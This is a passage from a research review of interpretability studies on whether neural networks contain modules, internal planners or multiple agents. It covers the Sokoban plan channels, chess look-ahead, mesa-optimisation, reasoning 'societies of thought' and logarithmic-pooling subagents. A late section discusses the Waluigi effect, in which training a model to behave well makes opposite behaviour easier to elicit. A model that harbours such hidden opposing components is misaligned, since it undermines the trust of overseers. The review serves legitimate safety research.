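In the second layer, competition barely increased the gap. Even in an ordinary network, assigning each class to whichever arbitrary block of neurons responds to it most strongly produces a gap of more than 10 points. In the third layer, competition almost tripled the gap, which is much better evidence that training created functional parts. But removing a group still lowered performance on the other classes by about 9 points.

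Another comparison helps explain why standard experts fail on their own. Rossigneux and Haroun trained a network with the same competitive incentives but kept all the groups active. Different classes still produced their strongest activity in different groups, but accuracy fell when the researchers kept only the winning group at test time. The groups had specialised but had also learned to depend on one another, so a group had to be trained to work alone before it could do so.

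### Is an expert a module?

A module can perform one function using little of the rest of the network, and removing it impairs mainly that function. No single expert in a standard language model has been shown to have either property. Herbst and colleagues found that many experts have recognisable roles, at least on the passages where they are most active, but did not test what an expert can do with few others or which abilities the model loses without it. If *RouterInterp* is right that each expert has many unrelated specialities, removing an expert would cause small losses in many abilities.

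A group of experts in EMO is much more like a module. A group with an eighth of the experts can handle a subject almost as well as the full model, while random groups of the same size can't. However, the group isn't sufficient on its own, because it relies on all the model's attention heads, its shared experts and the matrices that convert tokens to and from internal states.

Wang and colleagues suggest that engineers could switch off groups associated with gambling or dangerous biology, but they tested only what happens when groups are kept, not when one is removed. Two subjects may rely on many of the same experts, even if each group works well by itself. EMO's groups are strong candidates for modules, but a double dissociation, for example between mathematics and history, would make the case much more convincing.

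### Why an expert isn't an agent

An expert is a fixed function of one token's internal state. It keeps nothing for the next token, so it lacks the private memory that Goldberg requires of an agent.

The router chooses between experts without comparing what they would produce. In the example with four experts, it picked expert 1 from the current scores and never computed the output of expert 2. Training made some choices more likely because they had reduced the error, but the router need not represent the consequences of a choice when it makes it.

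None of these experiments tested for goals or representations of the future inside an expert. They measured which words and subjects an expert or group of experts handles, and a group that is sufficient for mathematics could solve problems without planning. An expert could perform one step of a planning process that runs through many layers and tokens, but then the agent-like computation would belong to the whole process rather than to the expert.

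## Can a single network learn to plan and pursue subgoals internally?

Researchers have looked for internal planning mainly in networks that play games or move through simple worlds, where they know the rules, can work out which plans succeed, and can compare a network's internal states with its later moves. The most detailed account is of a small network that plays Sokoban.

### A network that solves box-pushing puzzles

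In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used model-free reinforcement learning to train a network on 10-by-10 levels with four boxes. They used the DRC(3,3) design from Arthur Guez and colleagues (2019). They gave the network 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for placing a box and −0.1 for each step, but no simulator of the game or search procedure.

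The network has 1.29 million parameters, and its internal state is laid out like the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers, one per channel, for every square. The layer updates these numbers with kernels, small sets of weights that combine a square's values with those of its eight neighbours, and it uses the same kernels everywhere on the board. Before each move, the network runs through the three layers three times, for a total of nine rounds of computation. A final part then uses the result to choose up, down, left or right.

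The layers are recurrent, so a plan could persist from one move to the next. The network also passes along a summary of the whole board, but otherwise each update moves information by only one square.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict which way, if any, a box would next move from each square. On hard levels the probe had an F1 score of 86.4 per cent, and it predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. A similar probe for the player's moves scored 72.3 per cent.

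To find out whether the network uses this information, they edited it. A probe computes a score p·h by multiplying the activations h by a learned direction p and adding up the products. The smallest change to h that raises the score to a chosen level α is

h′ = h + p(α − p·h)/|p|²

If p = (3, 4) and h = (1, 0), the score is 3. Raising it to 28 means adding 25/25 of p to h, which gives (4, 4), and 3 × 4 + 4 × 4 = 28. The researchers raised the score for a direction the network had not planned, set the scores for the other directions to zero, and checked whether the box moved in the new direction.

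It did so 49.3 per cent of the time. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have made the level unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall it would later have to leave. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. This count is generous, but a network that does not make a ruinous push may still be using its plan. Some edits may also have failed because the researchers edited only the box's current square, which left the old plan in place everywhere else. When they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

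Editing the player's planned moves worked only 20.7 per cent of the time, even by the generous count. The network seems to plan mainly where the boxes will go and to work out the player's steps from that.

### What the network does with extra time

Guez and colleagues had found that the network solves more levels if it sees the first picture several times before it has to move. Six such thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent, but the rate declined slightly with more than 16. Taufeeque and colleagues found with their probe that the plan became longer during these steps and predicted the network's later moves more accurately.

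The extra thinking time mostly prevented hasty pushes. On levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but failed with none, it placed the first box about four steps too early when it had no thinking time. Thinking time also helped more on levels with long solutions.

The trained network sometimes gains time to plan by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most starting within the first five moves. To test whether the cycles were accidental, they compared the plan during cycles with the plan at the same points in other episodes. On hard levels, plans were worse when a cycle began (an F1 score of 51 per cent, compared with 68) and improved faster while it lasted (by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60).

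The researchers also forced the network to take six thinking steps at the start, which removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles. When they replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the network then followed the same route for at least 30 moves in at least 60 per cent of levels. Most of the cycles therefore seem to give the network time to compute, though some are probably accidents.

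### Channels that store paths

A probe can mix useful signals with others that merely accompany them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the same network without probes and found that they could read much of the plan directly from individual channels. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means that the network will push a box right from that square. They sorted the 96 channels of the hidden state as follows:

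| What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|
| Future moves of boxes | 20 |
| Future moves of the player | 10 |
| Paths in several directions combined | 29 |
| The next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The first three groups, 59 channels in total, are the path channels. Some cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs both kinds because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and the second push is then transferred to the short-term channel.

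To test whether the path channels work as a memory, the researchers erased what each had stored at the previous step and let the network recompute it from the other channels and the current picture. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Doing it to the other 37 channels cut the rate by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

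Editing the box channels changed the next action in 86.3 per cent of cases, slightly above the probe's best figure. Editing the next-action channels worked at least 98.9 per cent of the time, but this is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because those channels feed the output almost directly and editing them is close to editing the output itself.

### A plan extended, blocked and revised

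The network builds its paths with what Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels. Suppose a box is on the first square of a corridor and its target is the fifth. The network first activates its "box right" channel at the box, on square 1, and just before the target, on square 4. One update extends the activation forwards from square 1 to square 2 and backwards from square 4 to square 3. The channel is now active on squares 1 to 4, which is a complete plan. Other kernels let a path turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so paths tend to run straight until something stops them.

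The researchers traced a harder case on a 20-by-20 level. The chain growing backwards from the target reached a junction where it could go straight or turn, and it went straight because the kernels for that route are stronger. It later turned at a wall and continued until it reached a dead end at another wall.

Walls put negative values into the path channels. The chain had grown backwards from the target, and the forward kernels now carried the negative value forwards along it, towards the junction. This weakened the straight route there, and the turn, which had earlier been weaker, became active. The chain grew along this second route until it joined the chain coming from the box, and by step 28 the network had a correct plan.

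Taufeeque and colleagues checked this explanation by making the negative values at the dead end positive. The network stopped backtracking and planned a path through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, in cases where a planned square lost more than half its activation just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term channels. They attribute the lower figure to other mechanisms that also use negative values in the short-term channels.

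One of these mechanisms chooses between competing routes. On a level with two equally good paths, both were active at first, then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both paths stayed active. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. The later work shows that the network holds competing routes and selects between them, but by a cruder method than comparing their values.

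A further experiment shows how crudely the network chooses between paths. The researchers gave it two unfinished paths to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both stopped two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer path. When the longer path stopped three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The choice apparently depends on which path connects first, and with how much activation. The network usually chooses short paths because they take fewer updates to complete, although its path channels contain no measure of length.

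### How much of this is agent-like?

The Sokoban network meets the central conditions of the graded test. It represents future outcomes (where the boxes will go) and uses them to choose its actions, since editing a planned box move usually changes what it does next. When the researchers altered its representation of an obstacle, the plan changed to match. The plan also persists, since erasing the stored part does great damage.

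The evidence that the network represents a goal is weaker. Some channels mark the targets, and paths grow backwards from them, but the targets are also visible in every picture the network receives. In the 2024 study, a probe could partly read which target the network would fill next, but editing that information redirected the network in only about 5 per cent of cases on average. The network steers towards targets, and its routes depend on where they are, but nobody has isolated an internal state that represents its goal and that researchers can reliably rewrite.

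Separability is hard to assess in a network that only plays Sokoban. The path channels make up more than half the hidden state, and the network has no other ability that removing them could leave intact.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network an agentic mesa-optimiser, meaning a learned system that pursues an objective by internal reasoning. The network fits this report's working definition of "agent-like computation" if that definition allows the goal to be implicit in how the paths grow. However, it is one planner for one game, and nothing in these results suggests two agents with separate goals.

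Much of the algorithm also remains unexplained. Twenty-one channels have no clear meaning. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and comes back, and the researchers can't say what determines when it switches. Moving the player by one square, or slightly reshaping an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

Two results support the researchers' account of the part they do understand. They found the same kinds of channel and kernel in four more networks trained from different random starting points. They also used the account to repair the original network, which fails on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 because its paths fade with distance. After they made the kernels that update the hidden state 20 per cent stronger, the network solved such levels up to 25 by 25.

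### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an ordinary search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares like a token. It takes one position as input and outputs a probability for every legal move in a single pass. Playing this way, it has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It was trained on games that an earlier version had played using search, so it learned to reproduce the results of looking ahead, although it has no built-in search procedure.

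Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter for its decision to play the knight to g6, even though nothing happens on h4 until the third move (both studies of Leela count each player's turn as a move).

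They tested this by activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position in which the best move was different, and copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. They then measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)). Patching the third move's destination in the tenth layer lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. For comparison, patching the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

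One attention head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million attention values, and setting just the one for this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing all the head's other connections together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers took the heads for the piece that would be standing on the third move's destination square and blocked them from reading that square. If that piece is a rook, this should hide the rook's possible next moves but not its arrival. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

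A probe identified the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. The gap is too large to attribute to the probe's own computation.

### How far ahead, and how many lines?

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth turns. The fifth move's destination affected the choice of the first move in most kinds of puzzle, but the size of the effect varied widely. The probe's accuracy fell for later moves and was low for the seventh, though still better than on an untrained network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

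A planner should also consider alternatives, so Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other. This resembles the chess program in the first section, which changes its move when someone changes the value of a later position. The effects were smaller than in the puzzles with a single line, partly because the network's probability was already divided between two moves.

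### Could Leela be matching patterns?

The rival explanation is that Leela has learned a huge number of patterns. It may have trained on many positions in which a knight sacrifice on g6 opened a line for a rook, and learned to sacrifice the knight whenever the rook could reach h4. The square h4 would then affect the decision, and a probe could find it, without Leela computing the moves that follow the sacrifice.

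Some results count against a simple version of this. Jenner and colleagues chose alterations that changed Leela's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's, which should screen out obvious patterns. The experiment with piece heads is even harder to explain by a fixed picture of the board, because the damage depended on which piece would arrive on the square. Cruz also found that the head in the twelfth layer plays a similar role for the third, fifth and seventh moves, so it isn't limited to one move.

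Other results suggest that the network relies on patterns, or at least specialised tricks. The same head matters greatly when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and much less when the moves go to three different squares. It also responds more strongly when checkmate is near. Immediate captures are unusually common in Jenner and colleagues' puzzles (83 per cent, compared with 47 per cent before they selected the hard ones), and the effects they found were weaker in the puzzles without them.

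A chess program has to consider the opponent's replies, but neither study found that the destination of the opponent's move had a strong effect of its own when it differed from the squares of the player's own moves. Probes could find some information about the opponent's moves, so the network may use it indirectly. Alternatively, the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation.

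Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing on positions that weren't in the training data or on chess with slightly changed rules. A network that had learned how moves lead to one another should cope better with a new rule than one that had stored combinations.

On current evidence, Leela meets the condition on future outcomes in difficult tactical positions, and the two-line experiment is moderate evidence that it uses those outcomes to choose its moves. The process does not persist, because the network starts afresh with every position. Nobody has identified an editable goal in it. The look-ahead is not clearly separable either, because the attention heads involved probably serve simpler functions as well. Both studies used puzzles that favour look-ahead, so they do not show how often the network looks ahead in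 an ordinary game.

### Solving a regression problem in a forward pass

The term mesa-optimiser also covers something much less like an agent. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to continue sequences of numbers. Each sequence followed its own hidden rule, which a network had to work out from the numbers it had already seen, without changing its weights. The researchers proposed that the network uses gradient descent, the same method engineers use for training, to fit a small model of the sequence within its activations.

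In the simplest case, the small model predicts the next item by multiplying the current one by Φ, and its error on the items so far is

L(Φ) = Σ ½(sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ)²

Suppose the sequence is 1, −1, 1. The two steps so far give an error of ½(−1 − Φ)² + ½(1 + Φ)², or (1 + Φ)². At Φ = 0 the slope is 2, so a downhill step of half that size gives Φ = −1. The model has learned to change the sign at each step, so it predicts −1 next.

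A single attention layer can do this calculation if it leaves out the usual softmax step. Starting from Φ = 0, one step of gradient descent predicts

η Σ sₖ₊₁(sₖsₜ)

where η is the step size, sₜ is the current item and the sum runs over earlier items. This is what such a layer computes. It compares the current item with each earlier one (the product sₖsₜ) and uses the result to weight what came next (sₖ₊₁). Von Oswald and colleagues proved that suitable weights make the two calculations identical, including when each item is a list of numbers.

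A network could be capable of this without learning it in training. The theory requires each token to hold both the previous item and the current one, and the researchers found that the first layer of their trained transformers did combine them. A probe could recover the previous item almost perfectly. They report that gradient-based learning on such an objective described their trained models across a range of artificial tasks.

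*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that training a one-layer network without softmax leads to this solution if the first item of each sequence comes from a suitable distribution and the weights start in a particular simple form. One suitable distribution has independent coordinates that average zero.

Zheng and colleagues also proved that the trained network can be a poor learner. A layer has one fixed step size, which can't suit sequences of every scale. In the sign-changing example, the sequence 2, −2, 2 gives an error of 4(1 + Φ)², whose slope at zero is 8. The same step size now gives Φ = −4, so the network predicts −8 instead of −2. They show that a network trained on sequences with normally distributed starting points learns to take a gradient step but fails to recover the true rule. When the data don't meet their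 condition, training generally doesn't lead to ordinary gradient descent.

This is optimisation, but it isn't the pursuit of a goal in the world. The network reduces its error on numbers it has already received. It has no actions to choose between, and it doesn't compare the consequences of different predictions. A spreadsheet that fits a line through last year's sales does the same kind of thing. The Sokoban network, by contrast, works towards a board state that doesn't exist yet, and its outputs help bring that state about. A forward pass that solves a regression problem therefore fails the most important part of the graded test, even if the same term describes both networks.

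### Subgoals in a model that predicts actions

A network might also learn about goals from the behaviour of agents that pursue them. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) trained models on recordings of agents that visited coloured places in a set order. In one version the agents moved on a grid, and in the other a simulated four-legged robot had to control each joint. The models learned to predict the agent's next action and observation. The recordings contained no rewards, and no labels showing where an agent was heading.

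A linear probe could still decode the current subgoal from the grid model's residual stream. The probe's confidence in the correct subgoal grew as the model processed more of an agent's movements, as expected if the model was inferring where the agent was going.

The researchers then tried to set the subgoal themselves. For each subgoal, they trained a matrix U and changed the residual stream e at one layer to e + Ue, without changing the model's own weights. With a subgoal's matrix switched on, the model produced the whole series of actions needed to reach that place. Switching between matrices in the right order solved tasks that were longer than those in training and combined the subgoals in new ways. The matrices worked best halfway through the network, although the probe could still read the subgoal near the end. By then, presumably, the model has already turned much of the subgoal into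 a particular action.

Up to this point the researchers had supplied the subgoals and decided when to switch. They next trained a second network, the metacontroller, to do both. It reads the residual stream and produces a short code z, from which it builds the matrix. A switch β between 0 and 1 controls how the code changes:

new z = β × (proposed code) + (1 − β) × (old z)

The current subgoal continues while β is 0, and a new one replaces it when β is 1. The metacontroller received no labels marking when subgoals changed, but β stayed near 0 for long stretches and jumped towards 1 almost exactly when they did. Access to the whole recording, including future steps, gave the metacontroller an advantage during this training.

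For new tasks, Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the part of the model that used future information with a policy that uses only past information. They trained this policy by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only after it completed a full sequence of subgoals. Choosing single actions at random from the original model would succeed about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning would almost never receive a reward to learn from. Choosing subgoals made success far more likely, and the new system learned the tasks. None of the alternatives the researchers tested learned them within a million episodes.

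### Which part of the agent was already there?

The original model could represent the subgoal that an observed agent seems to have and carry it out step by step. The researchers added the metacontroller, with its matrices and switch, and then the policy and reward that determine which subgoals to pursue. Without these additions, the original model mostly reproduced the kinds of sequence it had seen and didn't produce new combinations of subgoals.

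A comparison suggests that the model helped produce the subgoals and did more than carry out commands from the added parts. When the researchers trained the model and the metacontroller together from the start, the metacontroller usually switched once at the beginning of a sequence and never again, and reinforcement learning failed. The useful division into subgoals appeared only when the metacontroller was trained with a frozen model that had already learned to predict actions.

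By the graded test, the original model represents something like a goal, editing this representation redirects the model's behaviour, and the subgoal lasts over many steps. But the representation is primarily a guess about someone else's goal, and the experiments don't show that the model compares the results of different routes before it acts. The finished system is closer to an agent because it chooses subgoals and has learned which choices bring a reward, though its policy could have learned this from experience without forecasting anything.

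The controller and the model communicate through a latent channel, and nobody specified what the controller's codes should mean. But engineers designed the division between the two parts, as in a pipeline, so the result is not an example of one network developing a complete planner by itself.

### Planning inside language models

A language model produces one token at a time, but some tasks are easier if it settles on a later word first, such as the rhyme that will end the second line of a couplet. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, found internal states corresponding to possible rhymes before the model began that line. Changing these states changed how the line ended. Kobayashi and colleagues call this compelling evidence of planning.

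This evidence is stronger than a probe alone could provide. Earlier work showed that a language model's hidden states carry some information about the next four tokens, but Jenner and colleagues point out that it didn't focus on whether this information affects the token the model outputs next.

The rhyme result meets the condition on future outcomes and, within one line of verse, the conditions on choice and persistence. Taufeeque and colleagues note that such explanations rest on measured effects and hold only for the prompts that researchers examined. In the Sokoban network, the same kernels extend a path on every square and every level, so a description of the weights covers untested positions. A study of selected poems can't show whether the model has a general planning process or a method specific to rhyme.

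Choosing a rhyme also takes much less planning than solving a Sokoban level. The model needs a target word and a route to it, but it doesn't have to find that a route is blocked, undo part of it and try another. To show that a language model can revise a plan this way, researchers would need a task with dead ends, a way to read the plan before the model writes any of it, and an intervention that makes a dead end look open, like the one that sent the Sokoban path through a wall.

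## Does one language model contain several interacting agents?

A network that plans may contain only one planner. Some researchers go further and describe a language model as a group of agents that argue or cooperate inside a single network. This description can mean any of three things:

- The model writes text that reads like a conversation between people with different views.
- Separate mechanisms inside the network produce the different views.
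- Each of these mechanisms is an agent, which represents a goal, chooses by future outcomes and keeps a lasting state that the others don't use.

Dialogue between characters in a language model's output is weak evidence that the model contains separate mechanisms, since a single playwright can write a convincing quarrel among six characters. Separate mechanisms also need not be agents. For example, a pocket calculator has separate circuits that aren't agents.

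### Voices in a chain of thought

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write long chains of thought that often sound like an argument. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai et al., 2026) proposes that these models reason well because they simulate a debate between perspectives with different personalities and expertise.

They collected reasoning on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects from two reasoning models and several ordinary instruction-tuned ones. Another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, judged whether each piece of reasoning contained four kinds of conversational behaviour. The increases over the ordinary model from the same family, in percentage points, were:

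| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and answering questions | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Shifting perspective | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Conflict between perspectives | no significant increase reported | 29.3 |
| Reconciling perspectives | 19.1 | 34.4 |

The figures adjust for the length of the reasoning and for differences between problems, so longer reasoning alone can't explain them. The judge also agreed reasonably well with a human rater. But the only behaviour with no reported increase in DeepSeek-R1 is a clash between competing views, which is the behaviour most typical of a debate.

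Kim and colleagues also had the judge count the voices in each text, rate their personalities and assign every word to one of them. The judge found five voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about a chemical synthesis, including a sceptical verifier and one that recalled similar reactions. It could count just one voice in an ordinary model's text.

The researchers checked the judge on 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers, and it assigned 82 per cent of the words to the correct speaker when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. This shows that the judge can separate several people's words. Because every debate had at least two speakers, the check doesn't show whether the judge would identify a single author in a diary that argues both sides of a decision.

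Kim and colleagues define a society of thought as text generation that simulates a social exchange, and the classifications support the claim that this occurs. They also describe the perspectives as internal, but showing that requires evidence from the network itself.

### One feature that doubles accuracy

For that evidence, Kim and colleagues used a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, which had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used a sparse autoencoder to describe the activity in one of its layers with 32,768 features. They chose feature 30939, which responds to expressions of surprise or realisation such as "Oh!", and added that feature's direction to the model's activations as it generated each token.

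They tested the effect on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 problems, amplifying the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while pushing the activations the opposite way lowered it to 23.8 per cent.

This intervention also increased all four conversational behaviours, so the feature causally affects the style of reasoning. It is less clear that conversation produced the gain in accuracy, because the amplified model also checked its work almost six more times per problem. In Countdown, a solver can test an attempt immediately and try another, so extra checking should help whether or not it sounds like a conversation. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, checking and similar strategies account for about a fifth of the gain, and the rest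 is a direct effect of the feature.

Amplifying another conversational feature, chosen at random, improved accuracy by only 4.2 points more than amplifying a random non-conversational feature. Most of the 28-point gain therefore seems specific to feature 30939.

If separate mechanisms produced a proposer and a critic, researchers should be able to suppress either one without stopping the other. Feature 30939 instead increased questions, answers, conflict and reconciliation together, so it looks more like a control for how often the whole model reconsiders than like one of several agents.

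Amplifying it also activated a wider range of personality and expertise features, even after adjusting for length. But a single process that wrote about finance and then about physics would also activate features for both. A stable group of features would be evidence of separate voices if it became active whenever the "verifier" voice appeared, and if removing it eliminated that voice but not the others.

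### Rewarding only the answer

Models can develop this style without examples of it. Kim and colleagues trained small base models by reinforcement learning on Countdown and on identifying misinformation. They rewarded correct answers and formatting, but not dialogue. A base model's output still came to include more self-questioning and more shifts in perspective.

They also fine-tuned copies of Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on either dialogues or monologues before reinforcement learning. The models fine-tuned on dialogues improved faster than those fine-tuned on monologues or on neither, particularly early in training.

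These experiments suggest that dialogue is a useful form for reasoning, which would explain why rewarding a model for correct answers can produce it. The early advantage may mean that dialogue helps a model learn sooner how to check and revise its work. Showing that the conversational form itself helps would require a comparison with monologues that contain just as many checks and corrections.

Neither experiment tests whether the voices come from separate mechanisms, and a single mechanism can learn to write both the objection and the reply. The voices share one chain of thought, which is available to every later step. By Goldberg's criterion, they would count as one agent unless each also had a private state, and none of these experiments tested for private states.

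### Training one model on a debate

Engineers can also start with a real debate between several copies of a model and train a single model on the results. Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, usually had five copies of a large model solve each problem, read one another's reasoning and revise their own. They kept reasoning that ended in the correct answer, and favoured cases in which an agent had made a mistake and corrected it after criticism. They then trained smaller models in three ways:

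- **Reasoning-enhanced fine-tuning** trains the student to reproduce a successful line of reasoning and its answer.
- **Data augmentation** trains it on up to three correct solutions to each problem that use different methods.
- **Process-aware distillation** first trains a reward model to score individual steps, then uses the scores in reinforcement learning.

In the last method, the student generates several solutions to a problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If four solutions score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. Each solution's advantage is its distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation, which is about +1.3 for the best solution and −1.3 for the worst.

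Across 120 experiments, the distilled models did 4.8 per cent better on average than a single agent and slightly worse than the full debate. Gains averaged 4 to 6 per cent on the kind of task used in training and 1 to 3 per cent on other tasks. Process-aware distillation gave the most consistent improvements.

The main baselines, a single agent and a full debate, don't isolate the benefit of learning from a debate. In many experiments the teacher was Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters as the largest Qwen student and more than 50 times as many as the smallest. A student might gain as much from training on solutions that one copy of the teacher wrote alone. Testing this is especially important because debate often does no better than a vote among independent answers.

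Luo and colleagues list six main findings, about accuracy, training choices, reasoning behaviour and performance on new tasks. None is about separate debaters inside the trained model. Luo and colleagues report that process-aware distillation improved self-checking and error correction, but a model can learn to try something, notice a mistake and correct it as one procedure, without separate debaters.

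The training also does little to encourage debaters to form inside the student, because the student learns from individual solutions and the method, by design, discards the agents' roles and the structure of their exchanges.

### Subagents as probability distributions

Researchers can divide a model into subagents mathematically, without looking for corresponding parts of the network. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) defines agent i as a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, such as the possible next tokens. The agent's utility from outcome o is log Pᵢ(o), so it favours outcomes to which it gives a high probability. This utility resembles the quantity that language models learn to maximise when they predict text.

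Several agents combine by logarithmic pooling. If agent i has weight βᵢ and the weights sum to 1, the combined distribution is

P(o) = (1/Z) Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is equivalent to taking a weighted sum of the agents' utilities and turning the result back into probabilities. An agent benefits from joining the group if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution:

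Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o)

Suppose two agents predict whether an outcome will be "yes" or "no". One gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.6, so their odds are 4 and 1.5. With equal weights, the pooled odds are √(4 × 1.5) ≈ 2.45, which is a probability of about 0.71.

If an agent's own probability of "yes" is x and the group's is p, its gain simplifies to

Δ = (p − x) ln(x/(1 − x))

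The first agent's gain is (0.71 − 0.8) × ln 4 ≈ −0.125, and the second's is (0.71 − 0.6) × ln 1.5 ≈ +0.045. Both agents favor "yes", but its pooled probability of 0.71 is lower than the first agent's 0.8 and higher than the second's 0.6.

No choice of weights can avoid this. The pooled probability always lies between the two agents' own probabilities. If both prefer "yes", the one that gives "yes" the higher probability loses. If they prefer different answers, both lose. Lee and colleagues prove that two agents with different beliefs about two outcomes can never combine so that one gains and neither loses.

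With three outcomes, both can gain:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Second agent | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |
| Simple average | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The agents agree on A and differ about the alternatives. One agent or the other rates each alternative at 0.01, so logarithmic pooling makes both unlikely and leaves more probability for A. Each agent gains about 0.04. With the simple average, A is no more likely than before and each agent loses about 0.09. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit one agent without harming another, and that in some groups no choice of weights lets every agent benefit from logarithmic pooling.

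### Why the theorems don't find subagents

The same mathematics makes it easy to divide any model into subagents. Lee and colleagues prove that every distribution with no zero probabilities is the logarithmic pool of any number of different agents, from two upwards. A model that gives "yes" and "no" equal chances could consist of two agents that give "yes" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, or 0.9 and 0.1. We can't tell from the model's output which pair is real, or whether the model contains two agents at all.

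Requiring every agent to benefit still leaves infinitely many acceptable divisions into agents. In the three-outcome example, the first agent could favor B slightly more and the second slightly less, so that the changes cancel in the pool. If the changes are small enough, both agents still benefit.

The definition also covers many things that aren't agents in the ordinary sense. For example, a weather forecast that gives rain a probability of 0.7 has a distribution over outcomes, but it does nothing to bring about rain. The definition doesn't require a subagent to choose by comparing future outcomes or to persist over time, and the theorems treat the model at a single time step.

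Lee and colleagues use the framework to explain the Waluigi effect, in which training a model to behave well seems to make the opposite behaviour easier to elicit. They name the benevolent component Luigi and its opponent Waluigi, after two video-game characters. Suppose strengthening Luigi would shift the model's overall distribution by 0.3 in some direction, but the distribution can shift by only 0.1. Other components must then shift it at least 0.2 the other way. If the components aligned with Luigi don't weaken, those opposed to it must strengthen.

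This follows from the assumptions that such components exist and that the model's behaviour stays close to what it was. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their subagents need not correspond to any circuit or persona inside a trained model. The theorems show what would follow if a network had such components, but researchers need other evidence to find them.

### Do personas have modules of their own?

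If a model had a separate module for each character it can play, asking it to speak as a teacher or a dog might switch off the default assistant's module and switch on another. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal features behind such characters in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model.

The model answered emotional messages as itself or as one of four personas: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. It also wrote stories about characters with strong emotions. Danilov and colleagues collected 42,500 samples and used sparse autoencoders to record which features were active at three layers. After filtering, they kept 108 features from the early layer, 225 from the middle and 196 from the late.

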